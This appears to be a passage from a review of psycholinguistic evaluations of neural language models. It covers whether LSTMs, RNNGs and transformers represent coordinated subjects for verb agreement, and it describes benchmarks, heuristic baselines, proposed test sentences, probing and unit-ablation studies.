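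Rules that use no tree can also do well on standard benchmarks. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, examined BLiMP and Zorro, two collections of sentence pairs generated from templates. In each pair one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Simple hand-written rules without syntax got 84.35% right on BLiMP and 93.97% on Zorro. For one set of Zorro pairs, it was enough to choose the sentence whose third-last word was "the". In BLiMP's agreement pairs, the noun that determines the verb's form is always the first noun in the sentence, so a rule can find it by position.

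Vázquez Martínez and colleagues argue that a success proves little if there is some unrecognized way to get it without grammatical knowledge, though they don't claim that language models actually use such rules. One such rule for the coordination test, "If the sentence contains 'that', choose the plural; otherwise match the last noun", gets all eight English cases right. It fails on the simple coordinated sentences that the Wikipedia model got right, so it can't describe that model, but it could describe a model like the One Billion Word LSTM.

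Baselines have since become more common. *BLiMPPI* (October 2026) is a benchmark for words such as "ever" that usually need a negative or similar context. It reports that n-gram models get 63.2% right on average, against 50% for guessing. This gives some idea of how much of a neural model's score could come from short word sequences.

None of this shows that every model relies on surface cues. The survey *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that BERT handles agreement almost perfectly, with no noticeable drop in performance when several misleading nouns intervene.

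### Sentences that would separate the accounts

A better set of sentences would put the cues in conflict with the structure. The following are proposals with predictions worked out by hand, and they assume three tree-free rules for two nouns joined by "and":

- "That" rule: expect a plural if "that" has occurred, and otherwise match the last noun.
- Last-verb rule: match the last noun if the latest verb is one like "fixed", which takes an object and no clause. Otherwise expect a plural.
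- Boundary rule: consider only the words since the latest "that" or comma, or since the start of the sentence if there is neither. If they include a verb, match the last noun. If they don't, expect a plural.

The first three rows are sentences that An and colleagues already used.

| Beginning | Correct verb | "That" rule | Last-verb rule | Boundary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door and the window ... | are | is | are | are |
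| I think that the door and the window ... | are | are | are | are |
| I fixed the door and the window ... | is | is | is | is |
| *Proposed:* I think the door and the window ... | are | is | are | is |
| *Proposed:* I fixed that door and the window ... | is | are | is | are |
| *Proposed:* After I fixed it, the door and the window ... | are | is | is | are |
| *Proposed:* The door that I fixed and the window ... | are | are | is | is |
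| *Proposed:* The men who fixed the door and the window ... | are | is | is | is |

Leaving out "that" gives the closest match to the critical condition. "I think the door and the window" and "I fixed the door and the window" have the same length and differ in one word. The first still requires "are" because "think" doesn't normally take a noun like "door" as its object. If a model's plural preference disappeared here, the preference would have depended on "that". If it survived, the model must be responding to the verb, though it could still be using the verb as a switch without building a tree. This test isn't possible in French because "que" is obligatory. The reverse case is "I fixed that door and the window", which has the word "that" but no embedded clause.

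In "After I fixed it, the door and the window", the verb "fixed" is in a clause that has already ended. Both nouns belong to the subject, so the next verb should be plural. A rule that switches to the last noun at "fixed" and stays there will predict "is". The singular pronoun "it" could also push a model toward "is", so half of the items should have "them" instead. A model could pass by starting over at every comma, as the boundary rule does. The Wikipedia model has a good chance of passing, given what Futrell and colleagues found about "as".

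"The door that I fixed and the window" has no comma for a model to use. "Fixed" comes right before "and", but its object is "the door", which is also the first half of the coordinated subject. A model that predicts "are" here has probably connected "and the window" to "the door" across the relative clause, or is relying on "that". Dropping "that" removes the second possibility, because all three rules predict "is" after "The door I fixed and the window". However, "is" can be grammatical if the relative clause continues, as in "The door that I fixed and the window is attached to was expensive". Such continuations must be very rare, but it would be sensible to ask people to complete the same beginnings first.

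"The men who fixed the door and the window" is a control for a model that has learned to predict a plural verb whenever two nouns are joined near the start of a sentence. It needs to be paired with "The man who fixed the doors and the windows", where the correct verb is "is" although both nearby nouns are plural. A rule that always uses the first noun would pass this pair but fail on "I fixed the doors and the window".

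Each sentence beginning should be tested with all four combinations of singular and plural nouns, with many different verbs, and in several networks trained from different starting weights. The size of each noun's effect matters as much as the preferred verb. For instance, in "The men who fixed the door and the window", neither "door" nor "window" should affect the choice of verb.

A pass would be easier to interpret than a failure. An LSTM might fail on the relative clauses because they are hard to process, as double nesting is for people, and still have the right trees for simpler sentences. But even if it passed everything, someone could write a longer tree-free rule that fits all the rows in the table. A fair test of that rule would use a new kind of sentence, chosen after the rule was written down.

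## Tests that the models fail or pass only in part

A rule that switches its weights after verbs like "fixed" helps a model with one task, choosing a verb after two nouns. A model with a general representation of coordination should also predict "and" when the verb is plural and the subject so far is one singular noun, work out the gender of a coordinated phrase, and handle "and" when it joins verbs. LSTMs have mixed results on these tasks, and training on parses helps less than one might expect.

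### Predicting "and" in a question

In the sentences so far, the nouns came first and the verb had to match them. The last experiment by An and colleagues reverses the order. In "What are the door and the window made of?", the verb comes before its subject, so its number gives information about a subject that isn't complete yet. The researchers measured the surprisal of "and" after three kinds of beginning, using 37 items in English and 24 in French:

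| Beginning | Verb | Noun | Coordinated subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the doors and ... | plural | plural | optional |
| What are the door and ... | plural | singular | required |
| What is the door and ... | singular | singular | ungrammatical |

They predicted that "and" would be least surprising in the second case, where "are" fits with "door" only if the subject is coordinated. They put the French questions inside a larger sentence, as in "Je me demande où vont le maire et ..." ("I wonder where the mayor and ... are going"), because direct questions of this form sound very formal and may be rare in the training text.

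No model in either language showed the predicted effect. The only significant difference was in the opposite direction. The large English LSTM trained on the One Billion Word benchmark assigned lower surprisal to "and" after "What are the doors" than after "What are the door".

This reversed effect is hard to interpret because the two beginnings end in different nouns. If "and" follows plural nouns more often than singular ones, the model could show the effect without using the verb. "What are the door" and "What is the door" differ only in the verb, so comparing them avoids this problem. No model showed a significant difference there either, and this result counts more against the structural hypothesis.

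The English items are also less strict than they appear in the table. "What are the door" can continue without "and", as in "What are the door handles made of?", and "What is the door and" can continue with a second question, as in "What is the door and where does it lead?". Both continuations shrink the predicted effect. People may also accept the singular verb, since English verbs that precede two nouns joined by "or" tend to agree with the first one. An and colleagues didn't run this test on people. But French doesn't form compounds like "door handles", and the French models failed as well.

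The models may also have failed because they had seen few questions. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) found that questions made up 0.07% of sentences in a sample of English Wikipedia and 39.84% in a sample of speech to children. At the Wikipedia rate, the 90 million words used to train the Wikipedia LSTM would contain only about 2,500 questions, and few of those would have a coordinated subject.

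Padovani and colleagues also trained small transformers on each kind of text, using about 4.3 million words of English per model. On the Zorro benchmark, the models trained on speech to children got 79.9% of agreement items right in simple questions, compared with 58.1% for the Wikipedia models. When a prepositional phrase separated subject and verb, the Wikipedia models did better, with 83.1% compared with 54.6% for the child-directed models. So exposure to questions matters a great deal, at least for models this small. Lack of exposure explains the One Billion Word LSTM's errors less well, because that model was trained on about 800 million tokens of news, which probably included far more questions.

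Such models can handle inversion by itself. *Structural Supervision Improves Few-Shot Learning and Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) tested whether models could learn a noun's number from a few examples and then use it in yes/no questions, where the verb precedes the noun. Accuracy fell in the questions, but all the neural models generalized at least moderately. The models in An and colleagues' test failed to use a mismatch between verb and noun as a sign that more of the subject was coming.

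The rules based on nearby nouns only determine the verb, so they predict nothing about "and". A null result would be expected from a model that relied on such a rule or on a switching rule, but also from one that represents coordination in statements and never learned to apply it in questions. The experiment can't distinguish these models, though neither would have a general representation of coordination.

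### Gender in French

French gender agreement tests a different phrase-level feature. Every French noun is masculine or feminine, and a predicative adjective (one that follows a verb like "to be") must agree with its subject. When "et" ("and") joins two nouns of different genders, the adjective is masculine, whichever noun comes first. In "Les prix et les dépenses sont importants" ("The prices and the expenses are important"), the adjective is masculine even though the nearer noun, "dépenses", is feminine.

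Gender is in some ways a harder feature than number. Speakers choose a noun's number to fit what they are talking about, but they have to learn each noun's gender separately. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (2024) argues that gender is the more abstract category for this reason, and lists An and colleagues' paper as one of the few studies of gender in language models.

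An and colleagues measured masculine expectation, which is the surprisal of the feminine adjective minus the surprisal of the masculine one. All the nouns were plural, so the article "les" did not indicate gender. They first tested single nouns, as in "Les coûts sont importants" ("The costs are important"), and three of the four French models failed. The expectations of the LSTM, the ActionLSTM and the RNNG trained on the French Treebank did not change with the noun's gender. Their later failures with two nouns are therefore not evidence about coordination, because a model can't combine the genders of two nouns if it hasn't learned them.

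The LSTM trained on 138 million words of the frWaC web corpus did respond to gender. The table gives its results for nouns joined by "et":

| Nouns | Correct as joint subject | Simple sentences | Control condition | Correct in critical condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine + masculine | masculine | masculine | masculine | masculine | masculine |
| feminine + masculine | masculine | masculine | no preference | masculine | masculine |
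| masculine + feminine | masculine | no preference | no preference | feminine | feminine |
| feminine + feminine | feminine | feminine | feminine | feminine | feminine |

"No preference" means the average didn't differ significantly from zero. With "ou" ("or"), where either gender is acceptable for mixed pairs, this model again chose the masculine after two masculine nouns and the feminine after two feminine ones. None of the French models treated "et" and "ou" in qualitatively different ways.

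The errors with mixed pairs are informative because a weighted sum could have avoided them. Let $a$ and $b$ be +1 for a masculine noun and −1 for a feminine one, and let $k + w_1 a + w_2 b$ be the masculine expectation. The sum gives the right gender for all four combinations if

$$
|w_2 - w_1| < k < w_1 + w_2
$$

A model that merely adds up features could therefore follow the French rule, provided that its constant preference for the masculine is large enough. Taken at face value, two averages of zero in the control condition mean that $k$ is about 0 and that the two weights are about equal. The nouns cancel out, and nothing makes the masculine win. (An average that isn't significantly different from zero may still be some way from it, so these values are rough.)

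In the critical condition, with sentences such as "Nous avons accepté les prix et les dépenses étaient importantes" ("We have accepted the prices and the expenses were important"), the same model correctly followed the second noun. This LSTM seems to do well on one part of the structural hypothesis and badly on another. It responds to whether the first noun belongs to the subject, but when both nouns belong to it, the model doesn't compute the right gender for the phrase.

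The critical condition is easier here than in the number test, though, because the verb "étaient" comes before the adjective. The input already shows that a new clause has begun when the model predicts the adjective's gender. In the number test, the model had to predict the verb itself.

The amount of training text probably explains much of the difference among the French models. *Do LSTMs See Gender?* retrained an LSTM on 80 million tokens of French Wikipedia. When there was no noun of the other gender between noun and adjective, the model chose the right adjective 98% of the time after singular nouns and 99% after plural ones. Its accuracy did not decline with as many as 11 gender-neutral words in between. So a plain LSTM can learn the gender of individual nouns very well from text alone. The study included no coordinated nouns, so it remains unclear whether the model would choose a masculine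 adjective for a masculine noun joined with a feminine one.

### Models trained on parses

One might expect a model to represent coordination better if it has seen trees during training. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) describes the general approach. A syntactic language model predicts a sentence and its tree together, as one flat sequence. For a coordinated subject, such a sequence might begin like this:

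```
(S (NP (NP the door ) and (NP the window ) ) (VP are ...
```

The ActionLSTM is an ordinary LSTM that predicts a sequence of steps, each of which opens a labeled bracket, produces a word or closes a bracket. *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2016) introduced the recurrent neural network grammar, or RNNG, which takes the same kinds of step. When an RNNG closes a bracket, it also combines the vectors for everything inside into a single vector for the phrase, an operation that an ordinary LSTM's equations don't include. After the bracket that follows "window" closes, "the door and the window" is one item in the RNNG's memory.

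Neither model receives the correct tree at test time. An and colleagues had each model keep a set of its most probable partial trees at every word, and computed surprisal by summing over that set. After "I fixed the door and the window", the set may include one tree in which the speaker fixed both things and another in which "the window" starts a new clause.

Training on parses gave the models no consistent advantage. With simple subjects joined by "and", the English RNNG did no better than the small LSTM trained on the same sentences, and slightly worse than the ActionLSTM, which doesn't combine phrases into single vectors. In French, the parses may have helped with number but didn't help with gender.

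The English RNNG's failure is odd given earlier findings. *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?* (2016) tested a variant with explicit weights that show how much each part of a phrase contributes to the phrase's vector. When "and" joined single nouns, most of the weight could go to the first noun or the last. In "both stocks and futures", for example, "futures" got 0.88. But when "and" joined full noun phrases, the model consistently gave "and" the most weight, with 0.98 in one example and 0.01 for each noun phrase. "The door and the window" also joins full noun phrases. If An and colleagues' RNNG combined phrases in the same way, the number of each noun should hardly have affected the verb, but the model's expectation of a plural verb did vary with the nouns.

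A possible explanation is that the original RNNG reads the words produced so far and the history of its own steps as well as the combined phrases, so "window" can influence the next verb directly. The 2016 study suggested that these two extra inputs may have led the model to learn misleading cues. It compared versions by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so lower is better. The full model scored 105.2. Removing the two extra inputs improved this to 101.2, while removing the store of combined phrases worsened it to 113.1, about the same as a plain LSTM at 113.4. Running the coordination test on a version without the extra inputs would show whether they are responsible.

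An and colleagues examined a different explanation, the way the treebanks mark coordination. The French Treebank has a special label, COORD, for the node above the conjunction. The Penn Treebank uses the ordinary label NP, so an English model has no explicit sign that a noun phrase is coordinated. They therefore compared English RNNGs trained with and without an extra coordination label.

In simple sentences, the label raised $k$ and lowered $w_1$ and $w_2$ in the weighted sum, bringing the model closer to $k > w_1 + w_2$, the condition for preferring a plural after any two nouns joined by "and". But plural expectation also rose for nouns joined by "or", where people mostly choose the singular after two singular nouns. The model seems to have learned from the label that coordinated phrases are usually plural, but not why. An and colleagues conclude that this model may have learned a generalization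 about coordinated phrases that differs from people's.

More recent models try to get the benefit of trees without annotated data. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, compared three designs that invent a tree for each sentence as a by-product of predicting words. They trained each on about 100 million tokens of English, together with an ordinary transformer for comparison:

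| Model | Agreement items in BLiMP | BLiMP overall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 85.6% | 76.3% |
| StructFormer | 84.2% | 73.5% |
| UDGN | 73.8% | 69.8% |
| GPST | 87.6% | 72.4% |

GPST, which builds phrases from smaller phrases somewhat as an RNNG does, did slightly better than the ordinary transformer on subject–verb agreement but worse overall. When Arps and colleagues retrained all three designs on the same text from different starting weights, each produced noticeably different trees from one run to the next. This makes it hard to say that such a model has learned the structure of English, even when it predicts verbs well.

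Better designs could still help. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (Zhao, Xve and colleagues, 2025) compares many ways to combine phrase vectors inside a transformer trained on parses, and recommends some over others. For coordination, the older experiments show that a model can have a place to store a phrase and still not store the right grammatical number there.

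### What frequency can explain

An and colleagues counted how often each kind of coordinated subject occurs with each verb form in the two treebanks. For subjects joined by "and" or "et", the counts are:

| Subject | English: plural verb | English: singular verb | French: plural verb | French: singular verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural + plural | 67 | 0 | 116 | 1 |
| singular + plural | 72 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
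| plural + singular | 11 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| singular + singular | 213 | 7 | 288 | 5 |

The English models did worst after two singular nouns, even though this is the most common combination. If they had learned the verb form for each combination separately, they should have been most reliable there. The ActionLSTM is the clearest case. It preferred a plural verb after a plural and a singular noun (11 examples) but not after two singular nouns (213 examples).

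Frequency can still explain part of the pattern if the models mostly reuse what they learn from subjects with one noun, which are far more common. But it can't explain why a model prefers a different verb when the opening changes from "think that" to "fixed", because the counts are the same for both openings.

The French Treebank has only 74 subjects joined by "et" whose predicate shows gender, compared with 489 whose verb shows number. This difference helps explain why models trained on the treebank learned number but not gender. The general shortage of predicative adjectives, which An and colleagues suggest as a cause, also helps explain it.

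However, rarity is a poor explanation for the larger model's trouble with mixed pairs. In the treebank, a masculine noun followed by a feminine one took a masculine predicate 10 times and a feminine one once. If such subjects are equally common in the web text, the frWaC LSTM was trained on about 3,000 of them. A model that matched the treebank's proportions would have a masculine expectation of about 3.3 bits, but this one had no significant preference. The estimate of 3,000 is crude, since web pages differ from newspaper articles and contain more mistakes, but it would have to be many times too high for the model to have had too few examples to learn from.

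### When "and" joins two verbs

"And" can also join verb phrases, as in "The author swims and smiles". Both verbs have to agree with "author", so a model must still keep track of the subject after "and". Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested this with pairs of sentences that differ only in the second verb. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. Some pairs used short sentences, such as "The senator smiles and laughs", and others used long ones, such as "The manager writes in a journal every day and likes to watch television shows".

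They trained an LSTM on the same 90 million words of Wikipedia that Gulordava and colleagues used. A second LSTM also learned to predict supertags, labels that describe how each word combines with the words around it. They used an n-gram model based on sequences of up to five words as a baseline, and recruited people online to judge the same pairs.

| Model or participants | Short items | Long items |
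|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | 51% | 50% |
| LSTM | 90% | 61% |
| LSTM trained on supertags as well | 90% | 81% |
| People | 94% | 82% |

Marvin and Linzen worried that a model might solve the short items from word sequences, since "smiles and laughs" is probably more common than "smiles and laugh". The n-gram model scored near chance, which suggests that these sequences didn't help much. A second shortcut is harder to rule out. The first verb always had the correct form, so a model could give the second verb the same ending without finding the subject. This would work for every item, short or long, but the LSTM's score dropped so much on long items that it couldn't have applied even this strategy reliably across several words.

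Hao found that "and" tends to push the Wikipedia LSTM toward a plural verb in sentences like these, which would also hurt its accuracy when the subject is singular. A model that represented what "and" was joining should not favor a plural verb there.

Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, extended the test to four more languages. They trained LSTMs on about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia in each language and averaged over five networks with different starting weights:

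| Items | English | French | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 94% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Long | 76% | 85% | 96% | 84% | 86% |

English was the hardest language in both rows. Mueller and colleagues expected LSTMs to learn syntax better in languages whose word forms show more grammatical information, and their tests moderately supported this. The same factor may have helped the French models of An and colleagues. A single LSTM trained on all five languages scored 69% to 73% on the long items, worse in every language than the LSTMs trained on one language, so learning coordination in one language didn't seem to help with the others.

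Training on parses does improve accuracy on long coordinated verbs. *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation* (2019) trained an RNNG and an LSTM on the same smaller set of sentences and averaged the results over ten networks of each kind. The LSTM got 78% of the long items right. The RNNG got 94%, which was better than the people in Marvin and Linzen's experiment.

The contrast with coordinated subjects probably arises because the RNNG's phrase vectors help mainly with distance. In the long items, the model can compress "in a journal every day" into one vector, which brings the subject closer to the second verb, and it only has to retain the number of one noun. In "the door and the window", the main difficulty is making the combined phrase plural when both nouns are singular, rather than distance.

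The 2019 study also retrained an LSTM of its own on the larger corpus and got 82% on the long items, where Marvin and Linzen had got 61%. That difference is bigger than the one between the small LSTM and the RNNG. It is a reason for caution about An and colleagues' results, which come from one trained network per model. A differently tuned LSTM might pass tests that theirs failed.

### Tests of newer models

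The standard tests came to include coordinated verbs but not coordinated subjects. Of the seven constructions in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, two have coordinated verbs and none has a coordinated subject. Padovani and colleagues used the same templates for a 2025 version that controls for how often each noun and verb occurs in the training text. Their small transformers did better after training on Wikipedia than on speech to children. In English, they scored 75% and 63% respectively when the test words came from the same source as the training text. But these scores average over all seven constructions, and the analysis of frequency effects covers only simple sentences with one noun.

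Some evidence suggests that current transformers would have no trouble with coordinated phrases such as "the door and the window". *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews tests in which clauses are nested inside one another. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa fell below chance when three extra words separated an inner subject from its verb. In 2024, Lampinen gave two versions of a larger model, Chinchilla, a prompt with two example sentences. The smaller version did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost all the nested structures. With eight examples, both improved significantly.

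Lampinen's result also affects how to interpret failures like the one on inverted questions. People in agreement experiments get instructions, whereas An and colleagues' models got only the beginning of a sentence. A model may have the relevant knowledge but not use it unless something indicates the task. Small LSTMs of that period generally couldn't learn from examples in a prompt the way large transformers do, but researchers could train them briefly on a few inverted questions with coordinated subjects and test them on new ones.

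Other results suggest that nearby nouns can influence transformers. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, a plural noun in a modifier reduced the surprisal of an incorrect plural verb by 2.4 bits on average when the subject was singular. People show an effect in the same direction. Most of the models also showed a smaller effect with plural subjects, but people did not. A transformer could therefore have the same trouble as an LSTM when "window" comes right before the verb, although "and" might be enough to overcome it.

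The change of architecture may also matter less than the growth in size and training data. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the same texts. On average, the LSTMs got 70.4% of BLiMP right and the transformers 71.9%. When the researchers removed sentences that gave direct evidence about a construction from the training texts, the scores on that construction averaged 66.7% and 68.8%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. These averages don't show differences between individual constructions, such as the transformers' large advantage on the hardest French participles. Testing An and colleagues' eight beginnings on LSTMs and transformers trained on the same text would show whether the architectures differ on coordinated subjects.

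## What it means to represent structure, and what is found inside LSTMs

An and colleagues write that their models build up representations of coordinated noun phrases. This could mean any of three things:

- Behavior: the model chooses verbs as if it had the structure. It prefers "are" after "I think that the door and the window" and "is" after "I fixed the door and the window".
- Readability: a researcher can work out from the model's activations (the values of its units) whether the two nouns form one phrase.
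- Use: the model's choice of verb depends on the activations that carry this information, so changing them changes the verb.

A model can choose the right verbs without representing coordination structure, and its activations can contain information that never affects its predictions. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) similarly distinguishes tests of a model's behavior, like An and colleagues' experiments, from probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict a linguistic property from the model's internal vectors.

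### A lookup table and a parser with the same answers

An and colleagues' English test of the two contexts has 37 items with eight beginnings each, or 296 beginnings. Consider two hypothetical programs that each take one of these beginnings and return a plural expectation in bits. One is a parser, which builds a tree, finds the subject of the next verb and computes the expectation from that. The other is a lookup table, which lists the 296 beginnings, each with a number copied from the parser.

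| Beginning | Lookup table | Parser | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| I think that the door and the window ... | finds the matching row | subject is [the door and the window], plural | 3 bits |
| I fixed the door and the window ... | finds the matching row | subject is [the window], singular | −3 bits |

The programs give exactly the same answer on every item, so no analysis of their answers could tell them apart. Testing another thousand sentence beginnings wouldn't help if the table had a row for each. But only the parser ever groups "the door" with "the window".

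Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a lookup table can reproduce any finite function, including one that another system computes with internal representations. Philosophers call the extreme case of such a table a Blockhead, after Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined one that could imitate a person in conversation.

Behavior can still rule out many explanations. If a rule gives the wrong verb where the model gives the right one, the model isn't following that rule, whatever goes on inside it. Testing new sentences can also rule out a lookup table of sentence beginnings that was complete before the test sentences were chosen. Suppose 1,000 verbs and 5,000 noun forms fit into "I fixed the door and the window". That makes 1,000 × 5,000 × 5,000 = 25 billion beginnings. The Wikipedia LSTM was trained on 90 million words, so even if every word had completed a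 different one of these beginnings, the model could have recorded at most 0.36% of them. If it chose the right verb for nearly all of a random sample, it couldn't be looking up whole beginnings.

Yetman describes a real test of this kind. Researchers trained a transformer on move sequences from the board game Othello and left out a quarter of the game tree. When they tested it on the full range of games, 99.98% of its moves were legal, about the same as for a model trained on games from the whole tree.

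Success on new sentences doesn't show that a model uses a tree, though. Four rows are enough to cover all 25 billion beginnings and their "think that" counterparts:

| Verb before the nouns | Last noun | Next verb |
|---|---|---|
| takes an object ("fixed") | singular | is |
| takes an object ("fixed") | plural | are |
| takes a clause ("think") | singular | are |
| takes a clause ("think") | plural | are |

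This is the switching rule written as a table. Yetman discusses "fuzzy" tables, which group inputs by shared features and give similar answers within a group, and argues that the groups represent those features. That seems right, but the features in this table are a kind of verb and the number of a noun, and nothing in it represents a phrase.

### Information that a model carries but doesn't use

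Yetman gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behavior. A successful probe establishes only that the information is there. The usual measure is mutual information:

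$$
I(R, z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)
$$

Here $R$ is the state, $z$ is the feature, and $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. If half of the test sentences have the control tree and half have the critical tree, the uncertainty about the tree is 1 bit. A probe that identifies the tree 90% of the time in each condition leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the state carries at least 0.53 bits about the tree.

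But in An and colleagues' sentences, each opening always occurs with the same tree. A probe could therefore score 100% by detecting a trace of the word "fixed" in the activations, even if the model never grouped the nouns. More generally, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the word vectors inside a model like BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. If the vectors preserve the words, a powerful enough probe can do the parsing itself. One partial remedy is to train the probe on some constructions and test it on others.

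Probes can also read information that a network doesn't use. Linzen and Baroni describe a 2018 study by McCoy and colleagues, who trained networks to turn statements into questions. "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" should become "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", with the main verb's auxiliary ("do") at the front. Some networks moved the first auxiliary ("don't") instead. Probes could read both auxiliaries from the networks' activations with high accuracy, whichever one the networks relied on. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) reports a similar result for an LSTM that restored missing case endings in Basque. Even where the LSTM predicted a wrong ending, probes found much of the information needed for the right one.

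Yetman uses a map of Toronto as a comparison. The map carries information about which ink the printing works had in stock, but nobody uses that information to get around, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes three ways to study a network's insides: probing, attribution (which scores the inputs by their importance to a prediction) and causal intervention. It argues that only intervention reveals the network's causal structure. *Language Models as Models of Language* matches types of evidence to three conditions that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023:

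- If a probe can read a property from the activations, they carry information about it.
- If removing the information makes the model do worse, the model was using it.
- If shifting the activations toward the correct value repairs the model's errors, the activations had misrepresented the property.

Yetman does not make misrepresentation a requirement for representation, because the same map can lead a traveler to the right or wrong place depending on how it is used. For coordination, though, repairing errors would be useful evidence. If a model predicts "is" after "I think that the door and the window", repairing the error could help show whether the model failed to form the phrase or formed it but failed to use its number.

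The main work of this kind on LSTMs dates from 2018 and 2019. The three studies below all examined the Wikipedia LSTM, the only English model that An and colleagues found to prefer the plural after "The door and the window". Its internal mechanisms, whatever they are, are therefore sufficient to produce that preference.

### Reading and correcting a subject's number

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained diagnostic classifiers to predict from the LSTM's activations whether a sentence's main verb would be singular or plural. The training data came from 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. They trained a separate classifier for each layer's hidden state, cell state and three gates, ten in all.

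The upper layer's cell state was the most informative. Averaged over the words of a sentence, its classifier's accuracy was 91% when the LSTM went on to choose the correct verb and 65% when it chose the wrong one. For the lower layer's cell state, the figures were 76% and 58%. Because accuracy was higher when the LSTM chose correctly, it is less likely that the classifiers had picked up information the LSTM doesn't use.

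Giulianelli and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each position in the sentence and tested it at all the others. The classifier trained at the subject did poorly a few words later, while those trained between the subject and the verb worked fairly well at one another's positions. So the LSTM seems to store number in at least two formats, one around the subject and another for carrying it forward. When the LSTM made an error, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun appeared.

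Based on this finding, the researchers stopped the LSTM just after the subject and compared the classifier's prediction with the correct grammatical number. They then used gradient descent to change the hidden and cell states slightly, moving the classifier's prediction toward the correct answer, and let the LSTM continue. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the LSTM had originally given "suggest" a slightly higher log probability (−5.70) than the correct "suggests" (−5.75). After the change, "suggests" was clearly more probable, at −5.69 compared with −6.44 for "suggest".

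Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the test sentences of Gulordava and colleagues (from 32 to 35 correct out of 41), and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense versions (from 261 to 279 out of 369). The nonsense sentences are better evidence because there are more of them. Since the procedure used the correct answer, the improvement doesn't show that the LSTM could have done better by itself. But the small change after the subject affected the LSTM's prediction of a verb several words later, which is evidence that the information is both readable and used by the LSTM.

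The classifiers were trained on subjects with one head noun, whose number is available as soon as the noun appears. In "The door and the window are", the subject looks singular until "and". Running the same classifiers on coordinated subjects could show whether their prediction changes to plural, and at which word. If the prediction changes at "and" after both "I fixed the door" and "I think that the door", that would suggest that the word itself favors a plural. If it changes only after "I think that the door", that would suggest that the LSTM also uses the words before "the door".

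More recent work on transformers gives reason for caution about reading whole trees from activations. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested probes trained on activations from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7b and BERT-large to estimate how far apart two words are in a sentence's tree. The probes were much more accurate than a baseline using the raw activations, but they tended to link words that were close together in the sentence. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", where "cat" is next to the verb, one type of probe gave more wrong parses than correct ones.

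The error may come from the models' own representations or from the probes, which could be biased toward linking neighboring words because most links in their training data do so. In the door-and-window sentences, "window" is next to the verb in both conditions. A probe with this bias could therefore identify only "the window" as the subject in the control sentences, even if the model had the right tree.

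### Number units and a syntax unit

A more direct way to test for use is to disable part of the network. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ablated the Wikipedia LSTM's 1,300 units one at a time, setting each unit's activation to zero, and measured how often the network still preferred the correct verb. Each condition had 600 sentences.

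Two units in the upper layer had an exceptional effect. Removing unit 776 hurt performance only with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 hurt it only with singular ones, so the researchers called them the plural unit and the singular unit. "Small change" in the table means a drop of less than 10%.

| Example | Full network | Without the plural unit | Without the singular unit |
|---|---|---|---|
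| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | small change | small change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | small change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | small change |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | small change |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | small change | 82% |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | small change |
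| Corpus sentences from Linzen and colleagues | 93.9% | 75.3% | small change |

Removing one unit reduced the network's accuracy to chance when the two nouns differed in number. Accuracy on short sentences such as "The boy greets the guy" was largely unaffected.

The two number units store grammatical number in much the same way as the made-up cell-state entry in the explanation of the LSTM's equations. Each unit's input gate opens at the subject and then closes, while its forget gate stays near 1 until the verb.

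To find what controls these gates, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track syntax. They labeled each word with the number of constituents still open at that point in the sentence, and trained a regression model to predict this number from the activations of all the units. They chose the words so that this number didn't simply increase with position in the sentence. The regression explained about 85% of the variance in new data, and a small group of units had unusually large weights. Removing this group significantly reduced accuracy in most of the conditions where another noun came between subject and verb.

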